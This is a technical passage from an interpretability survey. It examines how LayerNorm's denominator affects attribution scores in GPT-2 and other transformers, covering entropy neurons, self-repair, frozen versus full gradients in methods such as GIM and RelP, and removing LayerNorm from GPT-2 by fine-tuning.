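Neuron 2378 matters most when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one, which lets the model predict the second copy with high confidence. When they capped the neuron during the second copy at its average activation from the first, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

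Induction heads, the attention heads that detect and continue repeated text, help activate this neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled one such head in layer 5 by making it attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation dropped considerably. Disabling two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. Freezing the final denominator therefore also affects the scores of earlier components, because no gradient reaches the neuron through its effect on the scale, and so none passes back through that path to the heads that activate it. If an induction head both promotes the repeated token and activates this neuron, its score includes only the promotion.

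### The same neurons without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the denominator, they should stop working in a model without a changing denominator. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. They looked for last-layer neurons with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 were the top three in the original model, in a copy with ordinary fine-tuning and in the LN-free model. They then mean-ablated each one on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

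In the original model, ablating any of the three neurons raised the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. The effects were smaller after ordinary fine-tuning and practically zero in the LN-free model. Ablating all three together in the original model lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. We would expect this difference if increases and decreases in loss on individual tokens largely cancel. In the LN-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

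The ordinarily fine-tuned copy is an important control because fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning settings caused this, and note that the unembedding's null space became slightly smaller in both fine-tuned models. But the LN-free model has almost the same null space as the ordinarily fine-tuned one, and its neurons still write mostly into that space. This suggests that the neurons lost their remaining effect because the division was removed.

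GPT-2 XL was an exception. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating its top three neurons made the model more confident "rather than" less. But the lower entropy in GPT-2 Medium also means higher confidence, so it is unclear how GPT-2 XL differed.

A score of about zero for these neurons is correct in the LN-free model but wrong when it comes from a gradient that freezes the denominator in the original model, where the neurons do affect the output. The LN-free model's scores describe a network that lacks one of the original's mechanisms, as its overconfidence shows.

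### Self-repair through normalization

Entropy neurons lower the model's confidence by increasing the norm of the residual stream. In self-repair through normalization, removing a component usually reduces that norm, which amplifies the remaining components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies this effect alongside other ways a model compensates for an ablated component.

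They mostly used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each token, they compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's DLA, which they call its direct effect. If removing a head takes away 0.5 logits of DLA but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models on up to a million tokens, focusing on the 2% where each head's DLA was highest.

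The last layer of a Pythia model gives a clean test of the denominator's role. In these models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no later head or MLP can respond to an ablation in the last layer. Any self-repair must come from the final normalization. Let $G$ be the logit, $\Delta D$ the change in the head's DLA, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the denominators before and after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda derive

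$$\Delta G=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)G+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes 0.5 of DLA, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in the scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well, on tokens selected for high DLA. The denominator shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation. They suggest that the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, especially on tokens where many components promote the same answer. Subtracting it then shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement does not restore the length. Selecting tokens with high DLA strengthens this tendency, so the percentages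 do not describe ordinary tokens.

The compensation can exceed the original contribution. When the logit is positive, setting a head's output to zero raises it if the head's share of the logit is smaller than the fraction by which the stream shortens. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases for another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, even on tokens where its DLA was positive. In these cases the frozen score has the wrong sign as an estimate of the effect of deleting the head.

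To find the denominator's share of self-repair at other layers, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in DLA of all later heads and MLPs and assigned the rest to the final LayerNorm. On average, across many layers, this remainder was about 30% of the ablated head's original DLA. Elsewhere they describe the figure as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a DLA of 1 and later parts restore 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from the normalization, the share is 30% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

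The 30% also depends on their decision to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. They did this because heads with tiny DLA otherwise produce averages of thousands of percent in either direction. They acknowledge that, with the cap, the figure could partly mean that normalization more than offsets the head's effect in 30% of cases. They recommend reading it as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. The scale ratios are more direct evidence because they come straight from the forward pass.

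### How much compensation the gradients count

Neither gradient gets the size of this compensation right when a researcher deletes a component. Consider a small component that is perpendicular to the rest of the final stream, with a share $s$ of its squared length and a DLA of $D$. For a linear metric with value $G$, we have approximately

$$\text{exact effect}\approx D-\tfrac12 sG,\qquad \text{frozen score}=D,\qquad \text{full score}=D-sG.$$

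The frozen score leaves out the compensation, and the full gradient counts it twice. As the component shrinks towards zero, its influence on the stream's length falls, but the full gradient is calculated as if that influence stayed constant. This is why the full gradient exaggerated the effect of deleting the entropy neuron. For a component of this kind, averaging the two scores gives a value close to the exact effect. This correction does not carry over to components that overlap with the rest of the stream, or to effects that pass through several normalizations.

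### LayerNorm as a computing element

LayerNorm's division can do more than change a model's confidence. Baroni and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LayerNorm can compute complicated nonlinear functions in toy models, and a two-dimensional network is enough to show how.

Let the input be a point $(x,y)$ on the unit circle. The network adds a fixed vector $(2,0)$, divides the result by its length and outputs the first coordinate:

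$$f=\frac{x+2}{\sqrt{(x+2)^2+y^2}}.$$

The output is 1 at both $x=1$ (where it is $3/3$) and $x=-1$ (where it is $1/1$), and it falls between them to a minimum of 0.87 at $x=-0.5$. The network therefore responds to extremes, roughly as an absolute value would, although its only nonlinear operation is the division. If $x$ encoded temperature, very hot and very cold inputs would both give the highest output.

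Swapping one input for another shows how the two gradients handle this computation.

| Swap | Exact | Full gradient | Frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | +2.00 |
| $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ | −0.11 | 0 | +1.00 |
| $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ | +0.11 | +0.27 | +0.45 |

Freezing the denominator makes the output linear in $x$, so the estimate rises whenever $x$ does. In the first row the estimate is 3, although the real network's output can never exceed 1. At $(-1,0)$ the output is at its maximum, so its slope is zero. The full gradient therefore estimates no difference between the two extremes, which is correct, but also none between an extreme and the middle. Replacing the denominator with a fixed number would remove the computation, and fine-tuning would have to rebuild it with some other nonlinearity.

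This network shows what normalization can compute, but it doesn't show what trained language models use it for. Fine-tuned GPT-2 models reach nearly the same loss without LayerNorm, so any such computation in GPT-2 is either unimportant or can be taken over by other parts of the model. Entropy neurons are stronger evidence that language models use the denominator this way, because they occur in trained models and ablation shows that they work through the denominator.

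### Whether compensation should count

Edin and colleagues freeze the denominator because they think counting the compensation understates a component's contribution. The opposite view is that the rescaling is part of an ablation's effect, because rescaling activations is the model's normal behavior. The results of Stolfo and colleagues, published before Edin and colleagues' paper, support this second view.

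Both views accept the same facts about what happens to the denominator. They differ over which change to the model a score should describe. Write $f(c,\sigma)$ for the metric as a function of the component's output $c$ and the later denominators $\sigma$, and $\sigma(c)$ for the denominators that the model computes when the output is $c$. The two causal questions are:

- **Scale recomputed.** If the component had written $c'$ instead of $c$ on this input, and the model had computed everything afterwards as usual, how much would the metric have changed? The answer is $f(c',\sigma(c'))-f(c,\sigma(c))$.
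- **Scale held fixed.** If the component had written $c'$ instead of $c$, while every later denominator kept its value from the original run, how much would the metric have changed? The answer is $f(c',\sigma(c))-f(c,\sigma(c))$.

The full gradient gives a first-order estimate of a component's effect when the scale is recomputed, and the frozen gradient gives one of its effect when the scale is fixed. Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves $f(c',\sigma(c'))-f(c',\sigma(c))$, the part that goes through the scale. Whether the full gradient "underestimates" a component therefore depends on which effect we want to measure. If a head promotes the answer, its score may be too low as a measure of what it supplied at the current scale but still correct as the derivative of what the model computes.

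Freezing the denominator also does not consistently correct scores that understate a component's importance. It raises the score of a head whose removal would amplify the other components' contributions, but it reduces an entropy neuron's score to zero, because the neuron's main effect is to change the denominator. A researcher who froze the final denominator while looking for the parts that control a model's confidence would miss these neurons.

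The firing-squad argument is instead about what happens when a component and its possible substitutes change together. Normalization can produce this kind of redundancy. Suppose a stream is the sum of two vectors, both $(3,0)$, and the metric is the first coordinate after RMSNorm, 1.414. Deleting either vector changes nothing, because the division restores the length, but deleting both brings the metric to zero. The full gradient gives each vector a score of zero. Freezing the denominator gives each 0.707, and the two scores add up to the joint effect. In this case, Edin and colleagues are right that looking at one component at a time hides what the pair contributes. The analogy fails for entropy neurons, as it did for component $B$ in the two-component example.

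Rushing and Nanda offer a different reason to hold the scale fixed. An ablation can push activations into combinations that no real input would produce, so the model's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. They consider self-repair through LayerNorm a side effect of this kind, and suggest freezing LayerNorm during ablations or avoiding zero ablation. This makes sense for a head whose removal only incidentally reduces the norm of the residual stream. But they also say that self-repair makes a component's "true effect" unclear, and holding the denominator fixed does not resolve that problem.

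The reason for treating changes in the denominator as artefacts applies less well to entropy neurons, because they also affect the scale in unmodified runs. Their activations change when text repeats, and their weights stay large during training despite the penalty on large weights. Treating every change in the denominator as an artefact would discard this mechanism along with the side effects of ablation.

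A researcher can compute attribution scores both with the denominator frozen and with gradients flowing through it, since the second gradient takes only one more backward pass. For a last-layer neuron, the gap between the two scores is a first-order estimate of its effect through the final denominator. A neuron with a frozen score near zero and a large gap is a candidate entropy neuron. A researcher can check this by ablating the neuron once with the denominator recomputed and once with it fixed.

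## Experiments that compare frozen and full gradients

To measure how much freezing the denominator matters, an experiment has to change only the backward pass through the normalizations. Most published comparisons also change other backward rules. They use different standards of accuracy too, and a gradient that does well by one can do badly by another. Some compare the attribution scores with the results of activation patching, while others remove the highest-scoring parts of the input or the model and measure how the output changes.

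### Agreement with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP, their LRP-based version of attribution patching, on 100 pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in a swap of the two names. They used activation patching to measure the exact effects for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models, and estimated these effects with ordinary gradients and with RelP. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each estimate with the exact effects, first for ordinary gradients and then for RelP.

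| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
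| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where ordinary gradients were already accurate. The largest gain is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where ordinary gradients had almost no linear relationship with the true effects. RelP does worst on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where its correlations are between 0.55 and 0.62.

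These gains are not due to the denominator alone, because RelP also froze the gates in the activation functions. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, it halved the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two branches together. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also list a rule for freezing attention weights, but they did not use it in these experiments, so the gradient passed through attention as usual.

Even without normalization, freezing the activation gates can change a score considerably. For GELU, the gate on an input $x$ is $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Suppose a patch moves a neuron's input from −1 to 2, which raises its output by 2.11. The slope of GELU at −1 is slightly negative, so the ordinary gradient gives an estimated change of −0.25. Freezing the gate at $\Phi(-1)=0.159$ gives an estimate of +0.48, which has the right sign but is too small.

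Indirect evidence is mixed on which of the two changes matters more. Baroni and colleagues found that gradient estimates for GPT-2 Small's residual streams were no better after they removed LayerNorm from the model, which suggests that the gates account for much of RelP's gain there. But Mehri and colleagues found that in a vision transformer, freezing the denominators made a large difference and freezing the activation gates made almost none. Running RelP with only the LN-rule would separate the two effects and would take just one more backward pass per prompt.

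One very bad estimate can also ruin the Pearson correlation for an entire set. Suppose that of ten components, four have an effect of 1, four have an effect of −1 and two have no effect. If nine estimates are exact but one of the zeros receives an estimate of 10, the correlation is only 0.29. In Nanda's experiments, only the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small had bad estimates, so the correlation of 0.195 for that model's MLP outputs may mostly reflect that layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' plots for GPT-2 Small do show that RelP matches activation patching much better there.

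Correlation is also insensitive to scale, so it would still be perfect if every score were twice the true effect. A frozen denominator can make scores too large, and this test would not detect the error if all components' scores were inflated by a similar factor. The prompts also favour freezing, because swapping two names tends to leave the norm of the final residual stream nearly unchanged. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well frozen gradients predict the effect of deleting a component.

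### Circuit scores

Edin and colleagues tested how well their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), finds circuits. GIM freezes the denominators and makes two other changes to the backward pass.

One of these is to halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, as attention does with queries and keys. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but Gradient × Input predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full product twice, once through the query and once through the key.

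GIM's other change is to recompute the attention softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass. If several positions hold similar information, lowering one attention score has little effect because its weight shifts to the others, so the gradient with respect to each score is close to zero. The higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly and keeps more of the gradient.

Edin and colleagues used these gradients for edge attribution patching and evaluated the resulting circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They covered 11 combinations of model and task, using GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. For each circuit $C$, the benchmark keeps the selected edges and replaces the activations on all others with those from a counterfactual prompt. It then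 computes

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge replaced. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means it recovers all of it. The main score is the area under the curve of $F$ as the circuit grows from none of the edges to all of them.

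The average score was 0.93 for edge attribution patching with ordinary gradients, 1.56 for its best integrated-gradients version and 2.13 for GIM. Random edges scored 0.27. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out edges opposing the correct answer can produce a larger logit difference than the full model.

GIM has almost no advantage on a second measure, the area between the curve and the value 1, which penalizes circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. This measure also selects edges by the absolute value of their scores. GIM and integrated gradients both averaged 0.07, where lower is better, and ordinary gradients averaged 0.08. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's strength may be distinguishing positive from negative effects, which this measure ignores. They also object that it penalizes a method for correctly finding edges that oppose the answer,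 since their large absolute scores put them in the circuit.

The circuit results do not isolate the effect of freezing the denominator, because GIM makes all three changes together. The same problem affects another experiment by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who looked for circuits of sparse features that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP needed only one backward pass. But the experiment did not compare RelP with the ordinary gradient, and RelP again froze the activation gates along with the denominators.

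### Removing tokens from the input

Experiments that score input tokens provide cleaner comparisons. Ali and colleagues compared ordinary Gradient × Input with versions that freeze the LayerNorm denominators, the attention weights, or both. They used seven text classification datasets and two graph datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of molecules.

The activation test for text starts with a sequence of "unknown" tokens and restores the original tokens one at a time, from highest score to lowest. A good ranking quickly raises the probability of the correct class, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Freezing only the denominators increased this area on all nine datasets. It rose from 0.847 to 0.907 on the film-review dataset SST-2, and the average over the nine rose from 0.728 to 0.777. Freezing only the attention weights raised the average to 0.737, and freezing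 both raised it to 0.783. Freezing the denominators therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and it helps by nearly the same amount whether or not the attention weights are frozen.

The pruning test removes tokens in the opposite order, starting with the smallest absolute scores, and measures the squared change in the logits. Removing unimportant tokens should barely affect the logits, so a smaller change is better. Freezing only the denominators reduced the change on all nine datasets too.

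Edin and colleagues got less consistent results with larger language models. They evaluated GIM's parts on input tokens because this takes less compute than finding circuits, and they expect the results to carry over because both uses rely on the same gradients. Their two measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let $x_{1:i}$ be the input after replacing the $i$ highest-scoring of its $N$ tokens with the embedding of a space. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output $f$:

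$$\mathrm{Comp}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x)-f(x_{1:i})}{f(x)}.$$

Sufficiency uses the same formula but replaces the lowest-scoring tokens first. High comprehensiveness means that the output falls quickly without the top tokens, and low sufficiency means that it falls little without the bottom ones. Sufficiency can be negative if the bottom tokens were lowering the output.

Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's changes in turn, for five models and six datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, restoring the full gradient through the denominators reduced comprehensiveness for Llama-3.2 1B from 0.69 to 0.36. For Qwen-2.5 3B, it increased comprehensiveness from 0.61 to 0.67, but sufficiency worsened from 0.23 to 0.39. For Qwen, then, the full gradient was better than the frozen one at ranking the most important tokens, but worse at finding tokens that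 could be removed with little effect.

Without frozen denominators, comprehensiveness for Qwen-2.5 3B rose on five of the six datasets and stayed the same on the other. Across all 30 pairs of model and dataset, however, unfreezing the denominators lowered comprehensiveness in 22 and worsened sufficiency in 29, so freezing them usually helps as part of GIM.

The result changed when Edin and colleagues froze the denominator without modifying the ordinary gradient in any other way. Comprehensiveness improved in 16 of the 30 pairs, worsened in 13 and was unchanged in one. On BoolQ, it rose from 0.18 to 0.50 for Llama-3.2 1B but fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for Qwen-2.5 3B.

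### Why freezing works better with other changes

Averaging Edin and colleagues' scores over the 30 pairs shows how much the benefit of freezing depends on the halving of gradients at multiplications:

| Changes to the backward pass | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Frozen denominators | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Halving at multiplications | 0.49 | 0.56 |
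| Frozen denominators and halving | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All of GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Freezing the denominator raises comprehensiveness by 0.01 on its own and by 0.17 when the gradients are also halved. It lowers sufficiency from 0.60 to 0.58 on its own and from 0.56 to 0.32 with halving. Edin and colleagues observe that the two changes work much better together than separately, but they do not explain why.

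One plausible explanation is that the denominator and the multiplications distort the scores in opposite directions. All the models in this experiment have gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the normalized stream. With the full gradient, the Gradient × Input scores at the MLP's input sum to zero, as they do at any normalization. If the denominator is frozen and both functions are treated as linear, ignoring the activation function, then scaling the stream by $\alpha$ scales the product by $\alpha^2$. The slope of $\alpha^2$ at $\alpha=1$ is 2, so the scores sum to twice what they should. Mehri and colleagues prove this double counting for products in general.

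Freezing the denominators without halving changes the total from zero to twice the correct value. Halving without freezing leaves the total at zero, so only doing both gives the correct value. The error from freezing alone can also compound, because the backward pass may double the score at each gated MLP. A path through ten of them could count $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much as it should, relative to a path that bypasses them all.

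This would also help explain why freezing alone worked so well for Ali and colleagues, because most text classifiers in common use at the time had no gated MLPs. But it is not a full explanation, because Llama-3.2 1B has gated MLPs and freezing alone still greatly improved its scores on BoolQ. The argument also concerns totals under a comparison with zero, whereas Edin and colleagues compare each token with a space and use measures that depend only on the ranking.

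Results on image classifiers also show that the benefit of freezing depends on the other rules. LibraGrad freezes the denominators, the attention weights and the activation gates, and halves the gradient in gated MLPs. Mehri and colleagues removed these changes separately in EVA2-S, a vision transformer, using a variant of FullGrad that adds up scores from every layer. They covered the most important parts of an image first and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost. They also measured how well the scores picked out the labelled object. Higher is better for both measures.

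| Changes to the backward pass | Deletion | Object segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| All of LibraGrad | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| Denominators not frozen | 55.3 | 72.1 |
| Attention weights not frozen | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Neither frozen | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| None (ordinary gradient) | 50.9 | 51.5 |

Unfreezing the denominators lowers the deletion score by 18.8 points when the attention weights are frozen, but by only 4.4 when they are not. Freezing the attention weights improves the score when the denominators are frozen and worsens it when they are not. This interaction does not appear in the segmentation scores, where freezing the denominators adds 7.3 points in one case and 6.0 in the other.

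Mehri and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm is the most important source of error. The deletion scores for EVA2-S support this, but on segmentation, freezing the attention weights matters just as much as freezing the denominators. Removing the halving in gated MLPs worsened the deletion score by 4.3 points and the segmentation score by 8.3. Removing the frozen denominators had a smaller effect on segmentation. The activation gates made a difference of only 0.1 points on either test.

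LibraGrad also improves attributions for MLP-Mixer, an image model with no attention. Mehri and colleagues take this as evidence that attention is not the root of the problem. Some of their results are exceptions to the improvement from the full set of changes, which they describe as universal. For Input × Gradient on the vision transformer ViT-B, the full set raised the deletion score on ImageNet from 34.4 to 38.6 but lowered it on a set of X-ray images from 25.5 to 21.6.

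### Leave-one-out and deletion can disagree

A token-removal test replaces more and more tokens at once. Leave-one-out removes a single token, measures the change in the output and restores the token before removing the next. It is the input-level counterpart of patching one component at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two relevance-propagation methods using both tests, with the language model BERT and two sets of film reviews.

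CP-LRP, the method by Ali and colleagues, treats attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP propagates relevance through them. CP-LRP's scores correlated more strongly with the leave-one-out effects, but AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of importance. The experiment shows that two methods can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test. It varied the rules for attention, so it does not measure the effect of freezing denominators.

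You et al. attribute much of the disagreement with leave-one-out to two steps in attention, one of which is the softmax. When several attention scores are large but similar, the weights look evenly spread, and the local derivative gives little indication of the effect of removing one of the tokens. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be better in early ones.

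The other is multiplication, where AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors, so the scores depend on the order of the calculation. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the model multiplies the first two inputs first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6. But the leave-one-out effect of each input is 24 in both cases, because removing any input makes the product zero.

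The halving in GIM follows the same rule, so its scores can also depend on the order of multiplication. Freezing a denominator similarly makes scores depend on how the model computes its output. Applied to a single positive number, RMSNorm always returns 1 (ignoring $\epsilon$). With the denominator frozen, the input gets a Gradient × Input score of 1. If a programmer replaced the division with the constant 1, the function would be the same for every positive input, but the score would be 0. The full gradient gives a score of 0 for both versions.

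### How the standard of accuracy can favour one gradient

The same disagreement can arise between full and frozen gradients. Suppose a fixed background contributes $(0,3)$ to the stream, and three components add $P_1=(2,0)$, $P_2=(2,0)$ and $Q=(0,-2)$, giving $(4,1)$. The metric is the first coordinate after RMSNorm, which is 1.372. $P_1$ and $P_2$ supply the stream's first coordinate, while $Q$ raises the metric by cancelling part of the background.

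| Component | Exact effect of removing it alone | Full gradient | Frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | 0.107 | 0.040 | 0.686 |
| $P_2$ | 0.107 | 0.040 | 0.686 |
| $Q$ | 0.241 | 0.161 | 0 |

Removing $P_1$ halves the first coordinate but also shrinks the denominator, so the metric barely changes. Removing $Q$ changes it more. The full gradient ranks these effects in the correct order and has a correlation of 1 with the exact effects, while the frozen gradient reverses the order and has a correlation of −1.

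A comprehensiveness test removes the components cumulatively, starting with the highest-scored. The frozen scores rank $P_1$ and $P_2$ first, and the metric falls to 1.265 and then to 0, where it stays. The full-gradient scores rank $Q$ first, and the metric falls to 1.131, then 0.784 and finally 0. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.69 for the frozen gradient and 0.53 for the full one. Sufficiency (where lower is better) is 0.53 for the frozen gradient and 0.69 for the full one, so the frozen gradient does better on both measures even though it misorders the individual effects.

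The frozen gradient does better here because $P_1$ and $P_2$ can substitute for each other through the denominator. An estimate that includes this compensation scores better on single patches, but one that finds both members of the pair scores better under cumulative removal.

Other differences between the tests can change the result. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the scores, while Pearson correlation also depends on their relative sizes. Cumulative removal creates inputs unlike those the model normally processes, such as a prompt that is mostly spaces. The denominators on such an input may be far from their original values, and neither gradient reflects the new values.

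On the circuit benchmark, which uses trained models, Edin and colleagues score circuits built from the exact effect of patching each edge. These effects match activation patching by definition. On IOI in GPT-2, the resulting circuits score slightly higher than GIM's, at 2.30 against 2.24. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, however, they score only 1.21 on IOI, against 2.02 for GIM, and 0.85 on the questions about an object's colour, against 2.47 for GIM. A gradient method that predicted every patch in Qwen perfectly would have scored below GIM on both tasks, so GIM's high circuit scores are not evidence that it predicts individual patches better than the full gradient does.

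## Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

The third approach fine-tunes the model until it no longer needs to divide by the LayerNorm denominators, whereas full and frozen gradients both come from a model that still does. Heimersheim (2024) did this with GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded in their July 2025 preprint that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". For the version they presented at ICLR 2026, they narrowed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and claimed only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm.

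### One constant for every token

The method replaces the denominator of each normalization with a fixed number $\bar\sigma$, the average denominator over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

In this formula, only $x$ and its mean depend on the input, so the whole operation folds into the next layer's weights.

Freezing the denominator in the original model leaves the output unchanged because each token keeps its own denominator. At each normalization, an LN-free model divides by the same constant for every token in every prompt. This changes the output, so the model has to be fine-tuned to compensate.

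Suppose the streams at two positions are $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$, and the metric is the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The two vectors have the same direction, so the metric is 0.849 at both positions. Freezing the denominators at 3.536 and 7.071 leaves the metric unchanged at both positions. Dividing both streams by the average denominator, 5.303, gives 0.566 and 1.131. Until fine-tuning adjusts the weights, the first value is a third too small and the second a third too large.

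Heimersheim expected the replacement to work because denominators in GPT-2 do not vary much between tokens. The exceptions are the first token of a prompt and the end-of-text token, whose denominators tend to be much larger.

In an LN-free model, the full and frozen gradients are identical because the denominator is a constant, whose derivative is zero. Standard software for GPT-2 always applies LayerNorm, so Heimersheim's blog post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, works around it by setting $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$ and multiplying the gain by $10^6$. The denominator $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}$ is then almost exactly $10^6$ for any realistic input, and the gain cancels it. This also raises the fraction of relevance that survives LayerNorm in Ali and colleagues' conservation equation, $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$, from nearly zero to nearly one.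 TransformerLens overwrites $\epsilon$ when loading the model, so code posted by a reader in the comments resets it afterwards.

### The removal procedure

Replacing every denominator at once ruins the model. Heimersheim found that the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. He therefore removed the normalizations gradually while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public dataset similar to GPT-2's training data. Each removal made the loss jump, and training brought it back down before the next removal.

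The LayerNorm in front of an attention layer supplies the queries, keys and values. Heimersheim split it in two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because the values were more sensitive to the change. Each layer then has three normalizations to remove, and the whole model has one more before the unembedding. That makes 37 removals for GPT-2 Small and 145 for GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues kept the same order, going from the first layer to the last within each group. Their schedule for GPT-2 Small, where each step of training uses about 524,000 tokens, was:

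1. Train normally for 20 steps.
2. Remove the normalizations before the MLPs, one every 2 steps.
3. Remove those for the queries and keys, one every 2 steps.
4. Remove those for the values, one every 3 steps.
5. Remove the final normalization at step 104, then train until step 300.

Heimersheim found the order by trial and error. When he removed the final normalization first, the loss rose very high and was still 3.138 after 400 steps, though that run also skipped the initial period of normal training. The order of the layers within the MLP group made little difference to the final loss.

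Normalization may be harder to remove for the values than for the queries and keys because an overlong value goes into the residual stream at full size. An overlong query or key distorts the attention weights, but the softmax keeps these between 0 and 1. Heimersheim could remove the normalization for the values only after giving end-of-text tokens a separate constant. He also used this second constant for the first token at every normalization, and phased it out at the end of training.

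Baroni and colleagues could not use this recipe unchanged on GPT-2 Large and XL, because the gradients exploded. They also found a bug in how the original code treated the first token. Fixing it made removal smoother, but phasing out the separate constant then almost always caused a loss spike from which the model did not recover.

Two changes made the larger models trainable. The first was to keep updating the constants during fine-tuning. Heimersheim had computed these averages from 16 prompts before training, but fine-tuning changes the denominators, so an average can be out of date by the time it replaces them. Baroni and colleagues recomputed the average on each batch and fixed it when they removed the LayerNorm. For Large and XL, they used a moving average over batches.

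The second change was an auxiliary loss that makes the denominators more alike before and after they are gone:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of the final residual stream at position $s$ of sequence $b$, and $\lambda$ is between 0.01 and 0.1. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_{b,s}$ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The loss covers every token, so it pulls the lengths of unusually long vectors towards those of ordinary ones. In the example above, it would bring the lengths of $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ closer together until one constant worked for both.

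Training was still unstable. Sometimes the gradients grew over several steps, and sometimes a run failed in a single step, most often while removing the normalizations for the values. Baroni and colleagues believe both failures come from a mismatch between the constant and the actual standard deviation. They had to tune the learning rate and batch size, and often restarted from saved checkpoints. In some runs they could remove all the MLP normalizations at once, and likewise those for the queries and keys, but they always had to leave gaps between removals for the values.

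The final procedure takes 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL, compared with 1 and 14 for ordinary fine-tuning. XL has about 12 times as many parameters as Small but needs only 2.7 times as many steps.

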